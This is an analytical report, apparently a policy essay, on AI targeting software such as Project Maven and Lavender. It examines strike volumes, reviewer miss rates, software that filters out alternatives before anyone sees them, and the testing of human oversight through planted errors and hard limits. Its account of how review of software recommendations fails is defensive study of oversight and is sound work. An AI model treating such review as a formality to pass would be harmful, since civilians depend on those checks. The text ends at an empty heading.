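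Figures for Maven's load are easy to confuse because some count the targets the system can process and others count the targets American forces hit. Manson's capacity figures appear in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Counts of strikes appear in the CSIS article, Newsmax, Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* and Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*.

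| Figure | What it counts | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 a day | Targets Maven could process before it had language models | Manson, in GZERO Media |
| 5,000 a day | Targets Maven could process with them | Manson, in GZERO Media |
| More than 1,000 | Targets struck in the first 24 hours | CSIS, and Central Command in Vision of Humanity |
| 300 to 500 a day | Targets struck once the campaign had settled, after three weeks | CSIS, in Newsmax |
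| 11,000 | Targets struck by the 32nd day | The Trump administration, in Democracy Now! |
| More than 13,000 | Targets struck by 9 April | Central Command, in Vision of Humanity |

The strike counts are consistent. If about 1,000 of the 11,000 strikes came on the first day, the other 31 days averaged about 320 each. The capacity figure is at least ten times that later daily rate, so a shortage of targets probably didn't limit the campaign. GZERO Media doesn't explain whether "process" includes review by a person, which greatly affects how worrying the figure is.

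It is also unclear how much of the first day's total was due to Maven. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed, but Manson told Hendrix that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI". Hitting 1,000 targets in a day doesn't require checking them that day, because staff can prepare planned targets weeks ahead. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes the system, said that preparing about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months. For the war on Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Sankar has a commercial interest in the system, but if his figures are right and that person worked ten hours every day, each target got an average of 4.2 minutes.

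Manson also described an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. He was eventually clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is a second-hand account of one man's experience, and he may have been accepting labels for a list that other people would check. If nearly all the labels were right, it was reasonable to accept nearly all of them, but he had no way to tell which ones were wrong.

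#### How accurate is it?

Nobody has published an error rate for Maven in the war on Iran, and Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance. The older figures are poor. Manson's book puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain and sometimes below 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). Manson reported for Bloomberg in early 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for Maven.

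A single accuracy figure can't describe such a system, because models do worse on scenes that differ from their training pictures. *The world this wiki*, a set of personal notes and so a weak source, reports that success fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of jungle instead of dust. An accuracy figure also doesn't show how fine the model's categories are. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft once gave up on finer distinctions and had its model label only people and vehicles. Even if every "person" label were correct, the labels wouldn't help an analyst tell a fighter from a child.

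A detection error can lead to a mistaken strike only if reviewers miss it. If the software labels a tractor as a tank and an analyst deletes the label, the error only wastes the analyst's time. The number of mistaken strikes depends on how many such errors reach the reviewers and how many they miss.

### A day's work for ten reviewers

Suppose ten reviewers each work ten hours without a break, a total of 6,000 minutes, and 5 per cent of the recommendations they receive are wrong.

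| | 1,000 items a day | 5,000 items a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 6 minutes | 72 seconds |
| Wrong items arriving | 50 | 250 |
| Wrong items approved if reviewers miss 8 per cent | 4 | 20 |
| Wrong items approved if reviewers miss 18 per cent | 9 | 45 |

The staffing and the 5 per cent are invented. The two miss rates are the adjusted rates at which West Point cadets and young civilians gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice. If the miss rate stays the same, five times the volume lets through five times as many errors. If cutting the time per check from 6 minutes to 72 seconds also raised the miss rate from 8 to 18 per cent, the number of missed errors would rise about elevenfold, from 4 to 45.

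These laboratory rates may be too low for real targeting. At the cadets' estimated overall miss rate of about 31 per cent, which includes mistakes they shared with the software, 78 of the 250 wrong items would get through. The task was also short, and the errors were visible on the screen.

But the rates may also be too high. The participants had 7 or 10 seconds, much less than 72. They couldn't zoom in, open another file or ask a colleague. A reviewer who works on one region for months also learns what its barracks and schools look like.

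Most of the targets approved in this model would never be struck. If commanders picked 400 of the approved targets at random each day, they would pick about 2 of the 20 wrong ones, or about 4 of the 45. Later checks might stop some of those. But commanders don't pick at random, and a building wrongly labelled as a headquarters is more likely to be chosen than one wrongly labelled as a shed.

Refusals also take time. Suppose that each refused item needs another half-hour of work, and that reviewers wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the sound items and miss 8 per cent of the errors. At 1,000 items a day, they refuse about 94, which adds 47 hours of work. At 5,000 items, they refuse about 468, which adds 234 hours, more than twice what the whole team works in a day. Reviewers will soon notice that a supervisor facing that backlog has a strong reason to want fewer refusals.

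Higher volume strains some deconfliction checks more than others. A computer can compare 5,000 sets of coordinates with a no-strike list almost at once, so that check should keep up with any likely increase. Keeping missions apart is harder, because staff have to compare each mission with every other. With 400 missions there are 79,800 pairs, and with 1,000 there are 499,500. Software can dismiss most pairs because they are so far apart in place or time. But if the missions share the same airspace and hours, the number of real conflicts also grows about sixfold, and a telephone call to a partner's air force still takes as long as before.

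### What never reaches the reviewer

The model counts only the items that software shows somebody. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that a bigger danger is what the software leaves out. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander still sees the other possible targets. In a triage trap, the commander sees only the target the software selected, because the software has already filtered out the others and any competing explanation of what the building is.

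He describes a training exercise in which an AI system was watching a hotel's cameras. A role-player left by a side exit with his head lowered and a simple disguise. The system found no good match, so it moved that camera down its list and promoted others. An analyst later got a hint from another sensor that the man had gone, rewound the footage by hand and recognised his uneven walk.

Talbert admits that the anecdote doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows a gap in any catch rate measured on recommendations. A reviewer could judge every item on the screen perfectly and never learn about the man at the side exit. Volume makes the problem worse, because a reviewer with 72 seconds per item has no time to rewind unflagged footage.

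### Long shifts and rare errors

People watching for rare events start to miss more of them within the first hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines towards the end of their watches. He had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report when it made a double jump. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

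Mackworth's task is more like supervising an autonomous weapon than reviewing recommendations, since prompts keep a reviewer busy. But the prompts don't show which item is wrong. At 5,000 items a day, each of the ten reviewers gets 500. If 5 per cent are wrong, a wrong one arrives about every 24 minutes. If one in 200 is wrong, each reviewer gets two or three in a shift, about four hours apart.

Rare targets are also easier to miss, even before anyone gets tired. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people look for tools in simulated X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when only one bag in 100 did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they answer yes.

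Part of this is sound reasoning. Suppose a reviewer notices small family cars outside a supposed barracks, and this clue is 20 times as common at wrongly labelled buildings as at correctly labelled ones. The clue multiplies the odds that the label is wrong by 20. If half of all labels are wrong, the chance that this one is wrong rises to 95 per cent. If 5 per cent are wrong, it rises to 51 per cent, and if one in 200 is wrong, it rises to only 9 per cent. A reviewer who refuses an item only when it is more likely wrong than right would approve the building in the last case. That rule is reasonable when mistakes do little harm, but few people would accept a 9 per cent chance of bombing the wrong building if a second look could reduce it.

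In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that the effect nearly disappeared in a simple search task when people could take back their last answer, because many misses came from hasty key presses. Wolfe's group then found that with pictures more like real luggage, the chance to correct an answer helped much less. Letting reviewers withdraw an approval is therefore worthwhile, though it won't help with errors they never noticed.

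More accurate software can still reduce the number of errors that get past review, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. If better software cut the error rate from 5 per cent to 0.5, reviewers handling 5,000 items a day would receive 25 wrong ones instead of 250. If they then missed 30 per cent of those instead of 8, seven or eight would get through instead of 20. That is less than a threefold reduction, compared with a tenfold reduction in the software's error rate.

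### Two checks that share a record

Adding another reviewer catches more errors only if the reviewers don't all miss the same ones. Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of errors. If they are independent, the second catches 90 per cent of the errors the first misses, so only 1 per cent get past both. If both rely on the same stale database, the second misses every error the first missed, and 10 per cent get through. Of 250 wrong items, two or three would get through in the first case and 25 in the second.

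Most pairs of checks fall somewhere between these extremes. Let u be the share of errors that every check misses because they all rely on the same source. Let v be the share of the remaining errors that each check misses for reasons of its own, such as a moment's inattention. After n checks, the share that gets through is

u + (1 − u) × vⁿ.

In the table below, each check misses 10 per cent of errors when it works alone.

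| Errors that no check can see (u) | One check | Two checks | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 5.3 per cent | 5.0 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |

A force that tests its reviewers one at a time would get 10 per cent in all three rows, so it couldn't tell which row it was in. In the second row, the third reviewer catches almost no additional errors, although on paper the target has passed three reviews. Adding more readers of the same file can't reduce u, but a fresh satellite picture or a call to someone who knows the town could.

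Checks can also become dependent on each other when reviewers know about one another. A second reviewer who can see that the first has approved a target may not think a small doubt is worth raising, and the first may have been less careful because they knew a second would look. People can rely on software in the same way. Talbert lists "The AI already checked that" among the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. Before the Minab strike, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence.

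One advantage of shared causes of error is that somebody has to find them only once. A model that mistakes one make of civilian lorry for a radar vehicle will probably do so wherever that lorry appears. A reviewer who notices the mistake could get every such target withdrawn, as long as somebody is responsible for searching for the others.

### Twenty seconds per name

The best-known claim about rushed review concerns Lavender, a program the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that early in the war the army had allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying data. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly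 to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew from a sample of several hundred names that about 10 per cent were wrong.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definition.

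The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. A rule requiring an independent examination doesn't specify how long it must take, and the army gave no figure of its own. The officers' account rests on a handful of anonymous people and covers a particular period and kind of target, and outsiders can't check it against any log of review times. Talbert, who uses it as an illustration, calls the reporting "politically contested" and says his argument doesn't depend on it.

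If the officers were right, what the check covered was a bigger problem than how long it took. Suppose that 10 names in 100 are wrong and two of those belong to women. Confirming that each person is a man catches those two and misses the other eight, even if the officer spends 20 minutes on it. A longer review would help only if the officer used the time to check something else, such as whether the phone that linked a man to Hamas was still his.

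### Maven in Somalia and Syria

In November 2026 the monitoring group Airwars and the news site The Intercept published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which tries to measure how targeting software affects civilians. It starts from Manson's finding that the military brought Maven to Baledogle, a base in Somalia, in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so Namir Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures.

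| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths are explained by the increase in strikes. The first period had about 0.39 civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the first period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths are explained by a higher average toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, an increase small enough that it could be due to chance.

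Any of several other changes at about the same time could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rule that commanders be nearly certain the target was there and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. ACLED, an organisation that collects data on conflicts, dated the escalation from July 2017, five months before Maven. Some of the increase therefore falls in the "before" period, which would make the contrast look smaller than it was.

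Maven's arrival date is also a poor guide to when people used it. Manson told Hendrix that the first algorithms in Somalia judged each video frame separately, so the boxes flickered on and off and marked everything. The analysts found the boxes distracting and soon stopped using the algorithms. The project sent someone to work alongside the analysts and adjust the display, and eventually the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom nobody had seen. The strikes may therefore have had little to do with AI for part of the "after" period.

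A better comparison would sort strikes by whether staff had used the software, but the military rarely discloses this and may not always know. After an earlier strike that killed a civilian, Central Command told Airwars there was no indication that AI had been used. It then said it could not tell whether the strike was one of 85 for which an official had described using AI.

The Somalia figures don't establish that Maven caused any deaths, and The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed. But the figures weigh against a confident claim that the software protected civilians there. Shabibi found no evidence that it had, and a large improvement in accuracy would have made fewer deaths per strike more likely, although looser rules could have hidden a benefit.

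During the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that the vehicle was taking him home. The attack killed his two friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

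If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle that nobody had seen. But the commander then had to make an urgent decision, in the middle of a raid, about people he knew nothing about. Better detection can create more of these decisions without providing any more information about who is in the vehicle.

### Could the software give people more time?

Supporters of Maven think it takes over the tedious work and frees people to exercise judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran the project, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that before such software, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. They consulted several unconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts between terminals. An analyst who sees the image, the intercepted call and the position of friendly troops on one map is less likely to overlook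 one of them. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

Targeting software seems to save labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The software also records which data people used for each target, which could make mistakes easier to investigate. And because it doesn't get tired, it may detect a person in the bushes whom an analyst might miss at the end of a night shift.

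Whether analysts get more time to think depends on how a force uses the time that software saves. Suppose an analyst used to spend 100 minutes on a target, 97 of them collecting data. If software cuts the collecting to 7 minutes and the number of targets stays the same, 93 minutes are left for analysis. If the same staff handle ten times as many targets, each gets 10 minutes, which again leaves 3 for analysis. An official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times as fast and that language models multiply this by five. At fifty times the volume, each target would get 2 minutes in total, less than the 3 minutes the analyst originally spent on analysis alone.

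Commanders with fifty times the capacity don't have to order fifty times as many strikes. If the ten reviewers in the earlier example looked only at the 400 targets that commanders meant to hit that day, they would have 15 minutes for each. This is the best reply to alarm about the 5,000 figure. The reply holds if commanders choose first and reviewers then start from the evidence, but not if reviewers treat the rapid first sorting as a check already done.

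Outsiders can't tell which of these is closer to what happened in 2026. Central Command said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but didn't publish how long people spent verifying each target. Manson called for those figures, along with the number of sources staff use to corroborate a target. The exercise result doesn't settle the question, because a cell of 20 that matches the speed of a cell of 2,000 might not match its error rate.

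### When every target is lawful

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, an Israeli expert on international law, worry about the number of lawful targets software can find more than about people approving wrong ones. The law of war never requires a force to attack everything it may lawfully attack. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find more targets, and software removes that last limit. In Shereshevsky's example, a human-led process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 in a day.

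Suppose that every tenth strike kills one civilian and that each strike, taken alone, is proportionate. Then 100 strikes would kill 10 civilians, and a year of strikes at 50 a day, or 18,250, would kill 1,825, though no attack was unlawful. The proportionality test applies to each attack separately, so it doesn't limit the total. Better review wouldn't limit it either, because a reviewer who caught every error would still approve all of these strikes.

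Shereshevsky stresses that this argument is theoretical, unlike his experiment with Israeli personnel. The campaign in Iran partly counts against it, because American forces could reportedly process thousands of targets a day but struck only a few hundred. They may have been short of aircraft and munitions, or commanders may have rejected targets that didn't seem worth attacking. The argument applies better to a force that has plenty of bombs, short distances to fly and little wish to hold back. Shereshevsky leaves open whether such a force would cause much less destruction without the software.

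As one remedy, he and Shany consider a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume a strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. A fixed number would be easier to apply quickly than a judgement about what is "excessive". But lawyers would have to agree on what counts as high value, and Shereshevsky warns that the defending side might respond by placing more of its fighters among civilians.

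## Testing the safeguards and making them stronger

After two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people, American investigators found that the pilots had not reacted to a software fault as Boeing had assumed when it rated the danger. A commander who relies on operator review without testing it makes the same kind of assumption. The commander can test the review directly by inserting known errors into a unit's work and counting how many the unit stops. Other measures are easier to collect because software already logs them, but all of them can look good while the checks are failing.

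### Six measures and how they mislead

| Measure | What a good figure can hide | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted errors | Planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones | The share of sound targets that reviewers refuse |
| Time per review | A file left open during a telephone call | Which sources the reviewer opened |
| Override rate, the share of recommendations refused | Reviewers who approve without looking | The catch rate on planted errors |
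| Age of no-strike entries | Protected sites that have no entry | An outside list of schools and hospitals |
| Delay in partners' position data | Partners who send nothing | The slowest reports, and how many aircraft are silent |
| Near misses reported | Staff who are afraid to report them | Recordings and system logs |

A low override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers refuse, may mean that the software is good or that nobody is really reviewing its output. Suppose reviewers refuse 2 per cent of recommendations. If those were the only wrong ones, the reviewers caught every error, but if 10 per cent were wrong, they caught at most a fifth. Ordering reviewers to refuse more wouldn't help, because they could meet the quota by refusing recommendations at random.

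Staff could test the no-strike database by picking a few hundred schools and clinics at random from a public map and checking what share are coded as protected. Checking the age of no-strike entries would not have revealed the problem at Minab, where the school reportedly had no protected entry. Staff should also record when someone last confirmed each building's use. The date of the last edit is a poor substitute, since a routine update can put today's date on thousands of old records.

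Averages are especially misleading for position data because they can hide rare long delays. If 99 reports in 100 arrive within 5 seconds and the other takes 10 minutes, the average delay is at most 11 seconds. But an aircraft flying at 240 metres a second covers 144 kilometres in those 10 minutes.

A rise in reported near misses may mean that the checks are getting worse or that staff have started to report honestly. Investigators can often tell which if they can reconstruct what people saw. The 2021 review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul, cited in an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Such a review would be much harder if nobody could trace how software had nominated the target.

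Planted errors must also have a known right answer. In British targeting, according to the same article, a legal adviser considers whether a force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A test can show whether staff notice that a barracks is now a school, but not whether they were right to spare a commander who is secretly negotiating a ceasefire.

### How many errors to plant

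Suppose that reviewers catch all of n planted errors, and let m be their true miss rate. If each error is an independent test, the chance of a clean result is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Planted errors, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
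|---|---|
| 30 | 10 per cent |
| 100 | 3 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent |

To show a miss rate below 1 per cent, a unit needs about 300 planted errors and no misses. If it misses one, it needs about 473 in total, and if it misses two, about 628. A unit with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of catching all 300, so a good unit can easily fail this version of the test.

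Each condition needs its own 300 planted errors. A clean result from rested reviewers on a quiet day does not show how they perform at the end of a busy night, and a result on mislabelled vehicles does not cover outdated building records. Testing two speeds of work, two levels of tiredness and two kinds of error in every combination makes eight conditions, which require 2,400 planted errors.

Even 300 tests may provide less evidence than 300 independent ones, because one careless reviewer can miss several errors. If ten reviewers are each given 30 errors to catch, and the correlation between one reviewer's results is 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9. The 300 tests are then equivalent to about 77 independent tests, and the upper bound rises to roughly 4 per cent.

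A unit with a serious problem will find out much sooner. If its reviewers miss 10 of the first 40 planted errors, their true miss rate is almost certainly above 10 per cent, and the commander can start fixing the review without waiting for the other 260. Given how the cadets and civilians did in the experiments, this seems a more likely first result than no misses at all.

### Testing at the pace of operations

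Airports already test screeners during ordinary work, using software that adds images of guns or bombs to X-rays of real luggage and then tells the screeners whether they caught them. But this tests only the person at the screen. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover government testers had got weapons or mock explosives past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. A targeting test should likewise send some planted errors through the whole process, from nomination to release, and people from outside the unit should choose them.

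Somebody might strike a planted target. The safest way to test is on a copy of the targeting system that is disconnected from weapons, using old files for which investigators have since established the correct answers. Testing on the live system would be more realistic, but every planted item would need a block that no user could override, and engineers would have to test the block first.

The test also has to reproduce the real workload. Reviewers will look harder if they know they are being tested or if they meet an error every few minutes. If a team handles 5,000 items a day and one in 200 is a planted error, it takes 12 days to review 300 planted errors. Planting one in 20 cuts that to just over a day but makes planted errors ten times as common. A commander might use the faster test to compare screens or training methods and the slower one to estimate the real miss rate.

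Some planted errors should arrive in the last two hours of a night shift, while phones are ringing and a supervisor is asking for the list. If the catch rate falls from 95 per cent early in the shift to 80 per cent near the end, the miss rate has quadrupled, though the average for the shift might still look acceptable. The commander could then shorten shifts or move the riskiest reviews to the morning.

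American exercises have sometimes measured speed without accuracy. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes an AI assistant that this centre, the Pentagon's specialist office on civilian harm, tested with an Army corps. The assistant cut the time staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent. That could greatly help an overloaded team, but validation is itself a check for mistakes, and the report gives no figure for how many mistakes staff caught with and without the assistant.

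The centre's observers also found that exercises everywhere lacked a realistic civilian population, so teams couldn't practise noticing, for example, a bus beside a target. In response, the centre built a map layer of civilian life for Maven. Exercise planners could also use the layer to plant errors.

### Remedies for the user, the design and the organisation

In their study of Patriot and Aegis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and colleagues sort the causes of automation bias into three levels: the user, the technical design and the organisation. This helps in choosing remedies because a failure at one level may need a fix at another. The study does not cover time pressure, workload or stress, so a targeting unit has to account for those itself.

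#### Training

The CSET study recommends qualification standards that require users to show they understand a system's limits before they use it. One of its cases is Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023, which added more prominent alerts to the driver-assistance software. Drivers got no training, only a written summary that they could ignore. Four months later, regulators opened an investigation into whether the update had worked.

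Training works better when people see the software fail. In a 2008 experiment by the psychologist Elin Bahner and her colleagues, trainees who had experienced a diagnostic aid's mistakes checked its later advice more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told it could be wrong, though this did not eliminate inadequate checking. The main drawback of such training is time away from duty, and it goes out of date whenever engineers change the software. Operators should therefore complete a short requalification for each new version, with examples of what that version gets wrong.

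Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that armed forces are well placed to test and strengthen safeguards because they control their users' training and procedures far more than a carmaker does. She also warns that adding human control can make a system less safe. For example, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Tests should therefore compare the person and the software working together against each working alone. If reviewers at some step reject more good recommendations than bad ones, their time is better spent elsewhere.

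#### Changes to the screen

A simple change is to hide the software's answer until the reviewer has given one. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard made some people answer first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately, but they liked the designs less. Answering first gave uneven results in the military experiments, so it should not be a unit's only protection.

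Reviewers take longer when they work without the software's answer. If each unaided review takes 3 minutes and a force does them only for the 400 targets it means to strike that day, the work takes 20 hours, or two reviewers on ten-hour shifts. For a longer list, reviewers could check a random tenth of the items this way, which would also show how often they and the software disagree.

Showing the source and age of each fact requires no extra decision from the reviewer, and it directly addresses the error reported at Minab. There is little experimental evidence on how many errors it would catch. Most of the work is in the database, because somebody has to find out when each building's use was last confirmed. A blank date should count as old. But if half the records then carry a warning, reviewers will learn to click past it. The CSET study describes how the pilots of Air France Flight 447,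 which crashed in 2009, got so many alerts that they failed to recognise a stall.

Explanations take time to read, and the maze experiments suggested that they help mainly when a reviewer can check them quickly. A unit can test whether its own explanations help by giving two groups of reviewers the same planted errors and showing the explanations to only one group.

Designers also have to decide whether the software may overrule the user. Airbus aircraft have hard limits that the pilot can't exceed, while Boeing uses soft limits, which warn the pilot but can be overridden. A match with the no-strike list is a good candidate for a hard limit. At Kunduz, where staff overlooked a match, a hard limit at the point of weapon release might have stopped the attack. But a hard limit would also block a strike on fighters shooting at troops from inside a clinic, so somebody outside the crew would need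 the authority to lift it within seconds.

#### A second reviewer and a cap on volume

A second reviewer helps most when they have different evidence and can't see the first reviewer's answer. US Central Command did something similar during Operation Poseidon Archer, the 2024 strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. It brought analysts of civilian life into its targeting process, along with a "red team" whose job was to argue against a target. The Department of War doesn't say how many errors they found. Giving 400 targets a day a separate 15-minute review would take 100 hours, or ten more people working ten-hour shifts.

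War on the Rocks suggests giving part of this job to software that would continuously challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. A program could keep up with any number of targets, and an officer's seniority wouldn't affect its objections. But if it used the same database as the first program, it would repeat the same mistakes, which testers would quickly discover by planting errors.

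The right cap on volume depends on how long a proper review takes. Let M be the reviewers' total minutes in a day, t the time for each review, w the share of items they refuse and k the extra time each refusal takes. The most they can handle is

M/(t + w × k).

The ten reviewers in the earlier workload example have 6,000 minutes a day between them. If they need 10 minutes an item, refuse 5 per cent and spend another half-hour on each refusal, they can review about 520 items a day. That is slightly more than American forces struck daily once the campaign in Iran had settled. Capping reviews at that level need not reduce the number of strikes if commanders choose what to review first. When a cap does reduce strikes, some lawful targets have to wait and some will move away.

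Caps also address what *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls induced scarcity of time. The flight time of an incoming nuclear missile limits how long people have to decide, but officers quoted in +972 Magazine attributed the hurry in Gaza to their superiors. One said, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". If promotion did depend on output, a better screen would have done little to reduce the hurry. These accounts are anonymous, like the others about Israeli targeting, but a commander can check for the same incentive by reading the unit's performance reports.

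#### Authority to stop

The authority to abort matters only if people use it and somebody acts on the call, as nobody did on the Gettysburg. Exercise planners can plant an abort call from a junior sailor or a partner's liaison officer and measure how long the firing takes to stop. The drawback is an occasional false abort, which planners should also count.

Amoroso and colleagues point out that a person who overrides the software takes the blame if the override goes wrong, while a person who accepts bad advice can blame the software. Paperwork can make this worse. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on approving counter-drone equipment, under which officials who reject a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force. The order does not cover choosing targets, but if a targeting cell required a signed explanation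 only for refusals, tired reviewers would have a reason to approve. Asking for one short reason in both cases would remove the difference in paperwork.

### A five-second floor

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a legal minimum decision time of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule for operational need, and it would not apply to defences against incoming rockets, shells and similar munitions.

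ARI bases the lower end of its range, five seconds, on studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds to do so, drivers can't form even a minimal picture of their surroundings, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, so five is in the middle. For the upper end, ARI cites combat identification research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made people noticeably worse at telling friend from foe.

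The comparison with drivers is reasonable for the first step, noticing what is in front of you, but it is a weak guide to the rest. A driver has to steer through a familiar kind of scene, while a reviewer has to judge whether a claim is true, sometimes using evidence that isn't on the screen. Even drivers may need longer. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and her colleagues found that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

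The upper limit is based on a confusion between old data and time to think. When position updates are delayed by ten seconds, people see where aircraft were ten seconds earlier, but this does not show that spending ten seconds looking at a live picture would harm their judgement.

The past cases also offer little support for the five-second minimum. The West Point cadets had 7 or 10 seconds and still followed some wrong advice. The Israeli officer described spending 20 seconds on each name, four times the proposed minimum. ARI says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds before a Tornado was shot down in 2003, but the British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute. ARI concedes that five seconds might not have saved the aircraft.

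The exemption for incoming munitions is a bigger problem. The Tornado, the F/A-18 near Karbala and the jet that the Gettysburg shot down were all mistaken for missiles, and that mistake would have put them in the exempt category. A better exemption would depend on something other than the disputed label, such as whether the crew has a working link to the wider air picture or whether friendly aircraft are due in the area.

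Still, a minimum pause before approval would take little time. Five-second pauses before 1,000 strikes would total 83 minutes. The minimum would also stop operators from approving lethal force the instant a recommendation appears, and commanders could set longer pauses for ambiguous targets or crowded places. That makes it a sensible backstop for attacks that aren't urgent. But operators could simply wait for the button to light up, so a unit should also require an action, such as opening the latest picture, and use planted errors to test whether the pause helps.

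### Who is left to do the work

Providing second reviewers and fresh data requires staff, and the Pentagon has cut those who specialised in this work. The Civilian Protection Center shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to 9 by the end of September. Two officials confirmed in July 2026 that the number had not changed, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). They also said that the centre may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

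ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that the whole programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command, which was left with one person, had told Hegseth that it needed at least nine. ProPublica puts Central Command's staff in the programme before the cuts at 16, while the Los Angeles Times reported ten.

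The cuts also affected the tools for measuring errors. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), reported in May that the department had stopped funding a shared database of civilian harm that was due to begin operating in October 2025. By then the department had fully met none of the 11 objectives in its 2022 plan, although it had mostly completed seven by February 2025. The watchdog warned that the department might no longer be complying with a policy that federal law requires. The under secretary for policy did not agree that he needed a plan to ensure compliance.

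In April 2026 the same under secretary, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, and ProPublica reported that the programme could soon be partly revived. Before the cuts, the programme cost about $80 million a year, or about 0.007 per cent of the $1.15 trillion in the House of Representatives' defence bill for 2027. Cost alone is therefore a weak reason for leaving the posts empty.

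### Rules proposed in 2026

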